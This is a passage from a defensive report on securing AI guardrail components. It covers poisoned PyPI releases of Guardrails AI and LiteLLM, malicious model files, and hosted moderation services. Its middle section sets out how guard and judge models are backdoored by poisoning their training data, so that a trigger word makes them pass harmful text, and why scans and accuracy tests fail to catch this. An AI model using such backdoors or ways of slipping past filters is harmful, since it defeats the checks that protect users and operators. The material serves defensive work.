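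Gurucul gives a fuller explanation in an undated report, written after the incident had a CVE number. The report cites SECURITY_ADVISORY.md, which the affected company's shorter advisory also recommends for the full timeline. According to the report, the attacker stole an employee's personal access token, which lets a program act on GitHub as that person, and used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets used for publishing, which the attacker then used to upload version 0.10.1.

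The two accounts are compatible, because the attacker could have started other jobs to collect the secrets and then uploaded the package directly, without using the release process. Gurucul's version is second-hand, but it is probably right because the maintainers could examine their own GitHub logs and SafeDep could not. It does not explain how the attacker stole the employee's token.

### What the maintainers could not see

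Guardrails AI saw no requests to its servers from version 0.10.1 and found no sign in its logs that anyone had taken users' data through its systems. These findings are reassuring about the company's servers, but they are almost no help in judging what happened on users' machines, because the added lines contacted the attacker's website directly. If the second program copied the shop's keys, they would have gone to the attacker without passing through Guardrails AI.

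The lack of requests is weak evidence that few people used the poisoned version, since an application can run the framework without contacting the company. The size of the user base is a better guide. In September, Harvey put downloads at roughly 250,000 a month. That rate would mean about 700 downloads across all versions in two hours, including some of older versions and some by automated systems. The poisoned version therefore probably affected hundreds of machines at most, although downloads in May may have been higher or lower.

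To find out whether the malicious code ran on a machine, SafeDep recommends looking for the downloaded program in the folder for temporary files. If the program is there, the code almost certainly ran, but a missing file proves little, because malware can delete its own files and many systems empty the folder when they restart. Anyone who imported version 0.10.1 on Linux should assume the attacker has every credential that was on the machine.

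### The TeamPCP campaign

The attack on Guardrails AI was part of a much larger one. On the same night, the attacker published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, including 42 from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and 65 from the automation company UiPath. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions in all. Given this variety, the attacker probably wanted access to as many developers as possible and had no special interest in guardrails.

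The malware in the npm packages could spread to developers who had never installed a poisoned package. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add configuration files to the victim's repositories. When a colleague opened the project in the editor VS Code or in Anthropic's Claude Code, those files started the malware on the colleague's computer. SafeDep thinks the malware avoided the main branch of each repository, where reviewers would be more likely to notice a change.

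In its record of the attack, Google attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. SafeDep also does, because the website that supplied the second program for Guardrails AI displayed a message signed with the group's name. Anyone could write such a message, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

Researchers had already connected TeamPCP to an attack on Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* describes how the group kept some access after an earlier break-in because Trivy's developers had replaced only some of the stolen credentials. On March 19, 2026, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also pointed nearly all the version labels of the Trivy component for GitHub's build system to malicious code. The malicious code copied secrets before the real scan began, so the scans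 appeared to finish normally.

### LiteLLM in March

Five days later, on March 24, an attacker bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

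LiteLLM believes that the attacker got its publishing credentials through Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* supports this by showing that LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* adds that its build steps shared one environment. A scanner such as Trivy could therefore reach credentials that only the publishing step needed.

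Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the security researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack. The timing also fits, and the same group seems to have carried out both attacks, so Trivy is the most likely source of the LiteLLM compromise. LiteLLM's own report describes the two incidents only as possibly linked.

The company warns that users may have installed the poisoned LiteLLM without choosing it, as a transitive dependency of other software such as AI agent frameworks. It doesn't name any guardrail libraries. A developer can check a library by reading the dependencies listed in its package metadata, then the dependencies of each of those. On a clean machine, the command that shows details of an installed package also lists the other installed packages that depend on it.

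The period of risk was also longer than 40 minutes for some users. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their machines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that put the period at more than six hours. Using the longest estimate is safer, since checking a clean machine takes little effort.

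The damage was large for such a brief release. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 organizations. A link to the stolen data doesn't prove that the attacker broke into an organization, and some of the credentials may have expired or given access to very little.

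### LiteLLM in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, chief executive Dholakia lists separate environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, and signed container images (ready-made packages of LiteLLM and everything it needs to run). LiteLLM also adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that removes the need for a stored upload token. The project tells PyPI which automated job in which repository may publish. When that job runs, GitHub confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a credential that soon expires. An attacker who breaks into the build system between releases therefore has no upload token to steal.

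On October 21, this improved process published a malicious LiteLLM, version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's account of how that happened:

1. On May 27, an employee accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a server that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. Colleagues soon removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
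2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the server and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had not been restricted, so it gave full control of every repository.
3. The attacker used this access to run jobs that copied secrets from the build system, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would build LiteLLM from a different, malicious repository. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.
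5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to one physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. This made the attack easier, but it would probably have succeeded anyway because, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's stolen token.

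News reports from the first two days give a different explanation. LiteLLM initially suspected that the attacker had entered the server through a recently patched vulnerability and then found GitHub tokens in the server's logs. LiteLLM has kept its early updates online with a warning that parts of them are wrong. Jensen and Wang's report of October 23 replaces them.

PyPI offered the malicious version for an hour and 44 minutes, and the container images stayed available for more than two and a half hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in an hour and 44 minutes. If both counts are right and traffic was normal, about a fifth of the downloads were of the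 poisoned version. The rest were of older versions, presumably because many applications are set to install a fixed version. The number of downloads also isn't the number of infected machines, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two malicious programs in the package that ran whenever Python started. One stole credentials. GMO Flatt Security found that it had 16 modules, each searching a different place, and that it also copied model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database. The other program checked every hour for new instructions, which let the attacker run more code on the machine. Replacing the stolen keys was not enough if this second program was still running, because the attacker could use it to steal the new ones.

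GMO Flatt Security treats the October attack as separate from the one in March. Within about four and a half hours, someone was using Amazon cloud credentials stolen by the malware to test which AI models they could run.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source, build system and automated job that produced a package. It also contains the package file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. A user's software can check the signature, recalculate the hash and compare the job with the one it expects.

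If all three are correct, the user knows that the expected build system made the file and that nobody has changed it since. The attestation doesn't prove that the code is harmless, that the build system used the right source, or that an honest person started the build.

This difference determines whether attestations could have stopped each attack. In the table, we assume that the project already published attestations and that users' software rejected any version without one.

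| | LiteLLM, March | Guardrails AI, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 0.10.1 | 1.107.0 |
| Time until quarantine or discovery | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| How it reached PyPI | Direct upload | Direct upload | The project's own release process |
| When the code ran | On import, and at start-up in 1.82.8 | On import, on Linux | At start-up |
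| Would an attestation check have blocked it? | Yes | Yes, as the attacker published it | No |

In March, the attacker used an upload credential and bypassed LiteLLM's release process, so the malicious files could not have carried a valid attestation from that process. The Guardrails AI upload would also have failed a check for an attestation from its project's release process. However, the Guardrails AI attacker also had a GitHub token that could start automated jobs, and might have tried to start the official release process if PyPI had accepted only releases from it.

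LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that in the October attack, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. After March, the company had told users how to verify the signatures on its container images. The malicious image would have passed that check in October because it did come from LiteLLM.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog about the March attack, claimed that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is reasonable if it means the theft of a long-lived upload token, but wrong about poisoned releases in general, because an attacker who controls the approved job can still publish one.

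The October build records for the container image did contain one clue. They named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that checked for an exact match would have rejected the image. Jensen and Wang don't state whether the files on PyPI had attestations. Even if they did, the attestations might not have contained this clue, because PyPI's attestations identify the job that published a file, and that job ran in LiteLLM's genuine release repository.

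Better displays can help people notice a missing attestation or an unexpected source. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (November 2026) announced a new security tab on PyPI and clearer signs of where a package came from. Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key. Its new keyless process ties each signature to the identity of the job that made it. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but a hijacked job can still produce a valid signature.

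Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed all three attacks. GMO Flatt Security did this with version 1.107.0 and found three files that were not in the source code on GitHub. After the March attack, LiteLLM made the same comparison for its earlier releases to confirm that they were clean. The check is harder for packages that contain compiled code, because a reviewer has to rebuild the compiled files to see whether they match. It would fail if the attacker also changed the public source. The October attacker had enough access to do that, but a malicious change there would have been visible to anyone reading the code.

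## Can the models and services a guardrail relies on be trusted?

Comparing a package with its public source code checks only the code. Many guardrail components also download a model, sometimes through a script that runs during installation, or send text to another company's service. A list of installed Python packages doesn't include these models or services. A downloaded model file may run an attacker's program when the filter loads it, and even a file that runs no malicious code can contain a model that someone has trained to let certain messages through. A hosted service receives customers' messages, and its provider can change how it classifies them.

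### Model files that run code

A model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers, and a program needs instructions for arranging them. Python developers have long saved models with a module called pickle. According to Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought the maker of LLM Guard, pickle saves an object by writing a small program that can rebuild it. Loading the file runs that program. The program can call Python functions, so an attacker can add a call that starts other software on the machine that loads the file.

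PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, puts pickle files inside its own format, but it now loads only the weights by default. If a developer turns pickle loading on, PyTorch runs only functions from an approved list. Other software has had weaker safeguards. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in part of NVIDIA's Merlin, a library for recommendation systems, that let a malicious saved model run code as root.

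The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only weights and one JSON record of metadata, which describes the model. Hugging Face, which runs the main website where companies and researchers share models, created the format. A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to run, but the program may still do something dangerous with the metadata.

### Metadata treated as code

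NVIDIA's NeMo, a different product from NeMo Guardrails, is a framework for building and training models. A NeMo model file is an archive that contains the weights and a settings file. The settings file specifies which Python classes (templates for objects) NeMo should use to build the model and what values to give them.

NeMo passed these names to Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. NeMo's developers apparently expected Hydra to accept only classes, but it would call any Python function named in the settings. An attacker could name a function that runs text as code and give it a program to run. NeMo made this call before it started building the model, so the attack worked even if the weights were harmless. It also worked when a developer gave only a model's name and NeMo downloaded the file from Hugging Face.

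Palo Alto Networks reported the flaw, CVE-2025-23304, to NVIDIA in April 2025 and thinks it had existed since at least 2020. NVIDIA fixed it in NeMo 2.3.2, which checks each name against a list of approved packages, then imports whatever the name refers to and checks that too. The second check catches links from approved packages to dangerous functions. Such links also helped attackers escape LiteLLM's sandbox.

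OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, while TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports 7.8. As with the installation flaw in Guardrails AI, the higher score is for an attack that requires no action by the victim, so the lower score seems closer to the real risk.

Two other libraries, Uni2TS from Salesforce and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university, had the same weakness even though they work only with safetensors files. With FlexTok, an attacker could put the program in the safetensors file's metadata. Both libraries' developers have also fixed the flaws. At the time Palo Alto Networks published its findings, Hugging Face did not flag NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe or make their metadata easy to inspect.

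As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used these flaws. It sells a scanner that detects such files, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the danger, but the fixes confirm that the flaws were real. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Those libraries were not necessarily all vulnerable, but a developer who chooses a safe file format still has to trust the library that reads it.

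### Code from the model's repository

Some models have an architecture that the loading library doesn't include, so their publishers put Python files next to the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs those files if the `trust_remote_code` option is on. The option is off by default, but a developer who needs the model may turn it on without reading the code. Safetensors doesn't protect against malicious code in these files, because they are separate from the weights file.

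The publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can also change the files later. If the shop's software specifies only the repository, a new server will normally download whatever version is there that day. A server added in December could then run different code or use different weights from those the developer inspected in June. The developer can prevent this by specifying an exact revision.

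### Guard models with a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or an unusual writing style. To put a backdoor in a guard model, an attacker adds training examples of harmful text that contain the trigger and are labeled "safe". The model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, so anyone who knows the trigger can add it to a harmful message to get the message past the guard.

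In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors mainly in judge models, language models that score other models' replies. They trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to give scores from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples. The attacker's chatbot then put the trigger, a rare word, in every reply. The table shows how the result depended on the attacker's access to the training data.

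| What the attacker could choose | A realistic case | Average score before | Average score after | Replies given the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | Posting pages that a developer may collect from the web | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| The text and its labels | Working as an annotator | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| The text, its labels and which examples to poison | Publishing a finished model | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

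Before the poisoning, none of these replies got the top score. An attacker with the fullest access got the top score for 81% of replies by poisoning 1% of the examples. An attacker who can only post text on the web seems a much smaller threat than one who publishes a finished model and persuades others to download it.

Tong and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard by poisoning 10% of its training data. The share of unsafe text that the model passed rose from 45% to 83%. (The paper's abstract gives 89%, but its table of results gives 82.87%.) The model's accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.7%.

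A larger experiment found stronger effects in some models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models for several purposes. For one group, they trained general chat models to answer "safe" or "unsafe". These did the same job as a guard model, but were not ones a shop could download. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data. The table shows the strongest backdoor in each model.

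| Model | Harmful prompts passed without the trigger | Harmful prompts passed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8% | 96% |

Model size gave no clear protection, since the backdoor worked almost perfectly in both the smallest and the largest model. Hughes and colleagues don't explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted it. That model was the easiest to backdoor to stop refusing harmful requests, so its resistance was specific to the task.

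The result for Qwen3 is less impressive because 97% of the randomly chosen words or pieces of words tested in place of the trigger also made the model pass harmful prompts. An attacker wouldn't need to know the trigger, and a tester could discover the fault by adding a few random words to harmful prompts.

### Why scans and accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A file scanner looks for code that could run when a program loads the model. It can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers which ones make the model respond to a trigger. A signature doesn't help either if the publisher poisoned the model.

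An accuracy test fails for a different reason: the test messages are unlikely to contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a word that appears in one customer message in a million. If the shop tests a guard model on 1,000 real messages, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 0.1%. Even if one did, the shop would see a single miss, which would look like an ordinary mistake. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) contrasts backdoors with cruder poisoning, which standard safety benchmarks can reveal because the model misbehaves even without a trigger.

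A defender can search for the trigger directly. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 words and pieces of words, adding each one to about 150 test prompts and counting how often it produced the unwanted behaviour. That takes about 3.6 million model runs. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three other search methods, all more sophisticated, never found it.

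This overstates what a shop could achieve, because the researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may never try it, especially if it is a phrase or a style of writing. In some of the models, the trigger was the mention of a particular famous person. Hughes and colleagues used it only to make a chatbot more negative about that person, but similar training could presumably make a guard model let through abuse aimed at one individual.

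Further training may not remove a backdoor the shop can't find. *Be Kind, Rewrite* cites earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training. In the *BadJudge* experiment, however, training the judge on clean examples cut the share of top scores from 93.8% to 6.25%, and averaging its weights with another judge's cut the share to zero.

Neither Tong and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues report a backdoored guard model in real use; they made the poisoned models themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that few exist. Most attackers also have easier options, such as rewording a message until a filter without a backdoor passes it. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants reliable access to many chatbots and can get a compromised guard model widely adopted.

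### What hosted services keep

OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety are both hosted checks, but their documents describe different terms for customers' messages.

OpenAI states that it doesn't train on data sent to its programming interface unless the customer agrees, but how long it keeps data sent for moderation depends on how the shop calls the moderation model. If the shop uses the separate moderation endpoint, OpenAI says it stores no data from the request and keeps none in the logs it uses to look for abuse. Developers can now also get moderation scores in the same request that generates a reply. If the shop does this through OpenAI's Responses interface, OpenAI by default stores the response data for at least 30 days. It also keeps abuse logs, which may contain the messages, normally for up to 30 days.

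Microsoft's terms are less clear. *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* says that Microsoft doesn't use customers' inputs to train the filter and that the data stays in the region the customer chose. It also says that no input is stored "in the model", but that the service does store data to watch for misuse, and it doesn't give a retention period. Microsoft keeps uploaded blocklists until the customer deletes them. A shop that has promised to delete messages after a fixed time should get the retention period in writing.

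For many shops, the chatbot's main model is a bigger privacy concern than the moderation check. If OpenAI already runs the main model, it receives the conversation anyway, and its moderation endpoint keeps less of the conversation than the endpoints that write the replies. The check matters more when the shop runs the main model on its own machines, because the check may then be the only reason customers' messages are sent to an outside company.

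### Hosted models that change

A hosted check can start returning different results even when the shop's code, threshold and list of packages stay the same. Suppose the shop blocks messages with a harassment score of 0.40 or more, and an angry complaint about a kettle scores 0.35. If the provider updates the model and the same complaint then scores 0.45, the shop will block it.

OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind the endpoint, so developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. The guide's examples use a model name that ends in "latest", so a developer who copies them gets the changing version. OpenAI has also published a dated version from September 2024, and explains in its model documentation that developers can use such versions to keep a model's behaviour consistent.

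Providers can retire even a fixed version of a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company announced on April 28, 2025 that it would retire its older text moderation models, and shut them down on October 27. The retired names included one ending in "stable". OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Its current list of planned shutdowns includes no moderation model.

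Microsoft also asks developers to name a version, but the model may still change under that version. *Migrate from Azure AI Content Safety public preview to GA* tells developers to put a dated API version in each request, and lists only changes to the names of commands and data fields. A forum answer on Microsoft Learn about the related Azure OpenAI filter says that Microsoft can adjust the classifiers without changing the API version, and that it publishes no log of such changes. That answer is weak evidence of Microsoft's policy and concerns a different service, but the data and privacy document for Content Safety contains no commitment about model versions that would settle the question.

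| | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on customers' messages | No, unless the customer agrees | No, though customers can volunteer samples |
| Keeps messages | No | Stores data to monitor misuse, with no stated period |
| Version the developer can name | A dated model, or "latest" | A dated programming interface |

Hosted checks can also stop working. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025) records 90 minutes of increased errors in June 2025. When a developer requests a reply and its moderation scores together, a failed check can return an error instead of the scores while the reply still arrives. An application that looks only for a flag would then fail open, letting the reply through unchecked.

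### Running the check locally

A shop that runs a guard model on its own server keeps customers' messages there and decides when the model changes, but it takes on the risks of malicious files and backdoors and has to provide the hardware. Weights are commonly stored at two bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, which usually means renting or buying a graphics processor. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 gigabytes and can run on much cheaper equipment.

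The shop also needs enough capacity for its busiest day, and somebody has to restart the model when it crashes and decide when to replace it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so a small shop can't justify this work as a way to save on fees. If its main model is already hosted, the separate endpoint with a dated model version is probably the better choice for general moderation. A clinic or bank that keeps its main model in-house has a stronger reason to run the filter there too, using weights from a publisher it has grounds to trust.

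## How can guardrail components be run more safely?

A company that runs a guardrail component on its own server controls what that component can access. A filter receives text and returns a verdict, and it can often do both without a database password or an internet connection.

### One filter, deployed in two ways

Suppose the shop installs a guardrail package from PyPI. The easiest way to use it is to import it into the chatbot's program. The filter then runs in the main process, which holds the model provider's key, the password for the order database and the key for issuing refunds. That process can also connect to any address on the internet.

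The shop could instead run the package as a separate service in its own container. The service has no keys and runs under an unprivileged account, which can't change the system or read other programs' files. A network rule outside the container lets the chatbot send text to the service and receive a verdict, lets the service send records to the shop's log server, and blocks all other connections.

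The table shows what a poisoned version of the package could do in each deployment.

| Aim of the malicious code | Inside the main process | In the separate service |
|---|---|---|
| Copy keys | Gets the model, database and refund keys | Finds none |
| Read customers' data | Gets every conversation and the order database | Gets only the text it is checking |
| Download another program | Can use any website | Blocked |
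| Send data to the attacker | Can use any website | Blocked, unless a permitted connection can carry it |
| Change the filter's verdicts | Possible | Possible |

The code added to Guardrails AI in May only downloaded a second program, so the network rule would have stopped that attack at its first step. All three poisoned versions of LiteLLM contained their own code for stealing credentials. That code would have run in the separate service but found no keys there and had no way to send anything out. In March it sent stolen data to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's, so the list of permitted connections should contain exact addresses that someone has checked.

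Malicious code in the separate service could still let every harmful message through. If the service returned edited text, the code could also insert harmful content, such as a link to a fake payment page. The service should therefore return only a label and the positions of any characters to mask, and the chatbot's own code should do the masking.

The server that builds the container needs the same care, because a malicious start-up file runs as soon as anyone starts Python there. The server should have only the keys the build needs.

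Some components can't work without keys. A filter that calls a hosted moderation service needs a key and permission to connect to it. That permission weakens the network rule, since an attacker with an account at the same provider might be able to send stolen data there. A gateway needs a key for every model provider it calls. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but Obsidian Security found that an intruder on the server can also get the key that decrypts them. The shop should run its filters outside the gateway, give the gateway only the keys it uses, and set a spending limit on each key.

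### Pins, hashes and lock files

Pip normally installs the newest version of a package if the developer doesn't name one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the March attack estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations didn't name a version. It counts more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM gave the period as about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because, at the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads of all versions.

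A pin names the exact version to install. Pinning an older version would have protected the shop from all three attacks, because each attacker published a new version. A pin on one package doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies. To fix those too, a lock file lists the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, along with a hash of each file. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` isn't a lock file because it contains no hashes. In March, pinned dependencies also protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, according to a LiteLLM notice quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

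Checking hashes guards against an attacker who adds a malicious file to a version that people already use, though it would have added nothing to a version pin in these three attacks. Projects sometimes add files to an old release, for instance to support a new version of Python, and pip may prefer the new file if it suits the machine better. A version pin alone would allow the malicious file, but a hash check would reject it because its hash isn't listed.

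PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which partly closes this route. It announced the limit on July 22 in *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), two weeks after developers merged the change. PyPI knew of no attack that had used old releases in this way. It expected the limit to affect few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added files for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. PyPI tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because they have no standard way to confirm that a release is closed. Hashes also remain useful because a release still accepts new files during its first 14 days.

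A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one whose hash the developer recorded. If the shop had updated its lock file at noon UTC on October 21, it would have recorded the hash of the poisoned LiteLLM.

Container images need to be pinned separately. A tag such as "latest" is a label that the publisher can move to a different image. Help Net Security reported that four LiteLLM tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious image in October. A digest is a hash of the image itself, so it always refers to the same image. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) advises users to pin LiteLLM's image by digest.

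### Software inventories

A software inventory lists every component a company runs and where it runs. For guardrails, it should include transitive dependencies, image digests, model revisions, hosted services, and the person responsible for updating each one. If a package such as LiteLLM is poisoned, the company can use the inventory to find out quickly whether it installed the package, even if only as a dependency of other software, though the inventory doesn't prevent the installation.

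Replacing stolen keys quickly matters because attackers soon use them. According to Jensen and Wang, LiteLLM noticed the malicious release in October shortly before 13:00 UTC, more than an hour after it appeared. A user who learned of the attack then would have had about three hours to replace stolen Amazon credentials before the attacker began testing them.

The shop should create the package inventory when it builds the software and store it on another machine, because running pip on an infected server to list its packages would have restarted the October malware.

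### Short-lived publishing credentials

Trusted Publishing protects projects from the theft of stored upload tokens by giving a release job a credential that soon expires. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who changed projects' automated jobs to send stored tokens to outside servers. PyPI cancelled the tokens and found no sign that anyone had used them on PyPI.

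A project that switches to Trusted Publishing also has to revoke its old token. PyPI (2024) found that an attacker published a second set of malicious releases of the Ultralytics package with a token possibly left over from before the switch.

Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, provided that the compromised scanner ran in a separate job from publishing. LiteLLM would first have had to move its releases off the build system CircleCI, which isn't among the platforms that PyPI's incident report lists for Trusted Publishing. Short-lived credentials might also have stopped the May attack on Guardrails AI, but that attacker could start the company's automated jobs. LiteLLM was already using them by the October attack, but they didn't stop it because the attacker controlled the approved job.

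An operator can set expiry dates on its own keys, even though it can't control how its suppliers publish their software. LiteLLM's exposed master key still worked after 136 days. A key that expired after 30 days would have been useless to the attacker by then.

### Waiting before an update

A waiting period, which PyPI calls a "dependency cooldown", makes the installer ignore recently published versions. PyPI's incident report gives three days as an example. The installer uv already supports this setting, and according to the report, pip would add it in version 26.1.

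The table shows whether each measure would have kept the malicious version off the shop's servers.

| Measure | LiteLLM, March | Guardrails AI, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with an older version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashes, in addition to a version pin | No extra protection | No extra protection | No extra protection |
| Software inventory | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up | No, but faster clean-up |
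| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| Seven-day wait | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the PyPI package |

A waiting period in pip doesn't cover container images, so the shop would have to delay those updates separately.

If everyone waited a few days before installing new packages, malware might stay undiscovered for longer, since 13 user reports helped PyPI respond in March. But security researchers also scan new packages without using them on real servers. A few days should usually give them enough time to find malware, although malware that stays inactive at first could go undetected for longer.

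Waiting to install a new version prolongs exposure when that version fixes a security flaw. Attack code for LiteLLM's sandbox flaw was public from April 8, and by Obsidian Security's dates a stable fix came out on April 22. An organization that waits seven days before installing releases would have installed it on April 29, leaving its gateway exposed for 21 days instead of 14. Zenity Labs' decoy servers were already recording attempts to use the flawed endpoint. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, so attacks now arrive within hours.

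Suppose a new release has a 1% chance of being poisoned, and the flaw it fixes gives attackers a 1% chance of breaking in each day. Over seven days, the chance of a break-in is

1 − 0.99^7 = 6.8%

Waiting would avoid a 1% risk but accept a 6.8% one. With these invented figures, the two risks would be equal if the daily chance of a break-in were about 0.14%. The shop's real daily risk could be lower than that if outsiders can't reach the vulnerable feature. If a release fixes no relevant flaw, delaying it adds no such risk, so the shop should wait.

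### An exception for reviewed security fixes

Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose software updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, according to PyPI's incident report. This is convenient but risky. An attacker with full control of a project's accounts, as in October, could describe a poisoned release as an urgent fix. A better rule would let a fix skip the wait only after a developer has reviewed it:

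1. Confirm that the flaw affects the shop's version and setup, using at least one source outside the project.
2. Apply any workaround at once, such as blocking the vulnerable endpoint.
3. Download the fixed version without installing it, and compare it with the version in use and the public source code.
4. Run it on a machine without keys and check what it tries to contact.
5. Install that exact version by its hash, and keep the waiting period for every other package.

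The comparison would have exposed all three attacks, but it will become harder for LiteLLM because parts of its gateway are moving to Rust, a compiled language. If the review would take days, the shop can turn off the vulnerable feature in the meantime.

Updating often keeps each update small and easier to review. LiteLLM moved to weekly feature releases in April and in June focused its support on the four most recent stable lines. At that pace, a version could lose support after about a month. In November, LiteLLM announced a trial of a version with long-term support, which could let users get security fixes with fewer other changes.

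LiteLLM has also started a private registry that will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release, because it argues that a public patch shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. Organizations that use the registry will have time to upgrade, but everyone else will get the fix when attackers do, which makes a fast review more important.

### When a filter should fail closed

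Moving a filter into a separate service gives the shop another thing that can break, so the chatbot needs a rule for what to do when the filter returns no verdict. The chatbot should fail closed (not proceed) before any step that is hard to undo, such as issuing a refund, stating refund terms or sending customers' data to another company. A filter for rude language in customers' messages can reasonably fail open (let the message through), because the main model will usually handle a rude complaint well enough.

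The chatbot can fail closed without shutting down. If the grounding check is unavailable, the chatbot could show the written refund policy instead of a generated answer.

The code should also require a positive verdict, not just the absence of a negative one. LiteLLM's instructions for building an agent with grounding set Amazon's check to report unsupported claims without blocking them, so that the application can decide what to show. An application that looks only for the word "unsupported" would treat an outage as a pass. A shop, for example, should display a refund answer only when the check has returned "supported".

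The shop can detect missed checks by comparing the number of verdicts in the filter's log with the number of replies the chatbot sends. If the chatbot sends 10,000 replies in a day and the log contains 9,400 verdicts, 600 replies went out unchecked. Every few minutes, the shop can also send the filter a message it must block, to detect a filter that still responds but now passes everything.

### Logs without private text

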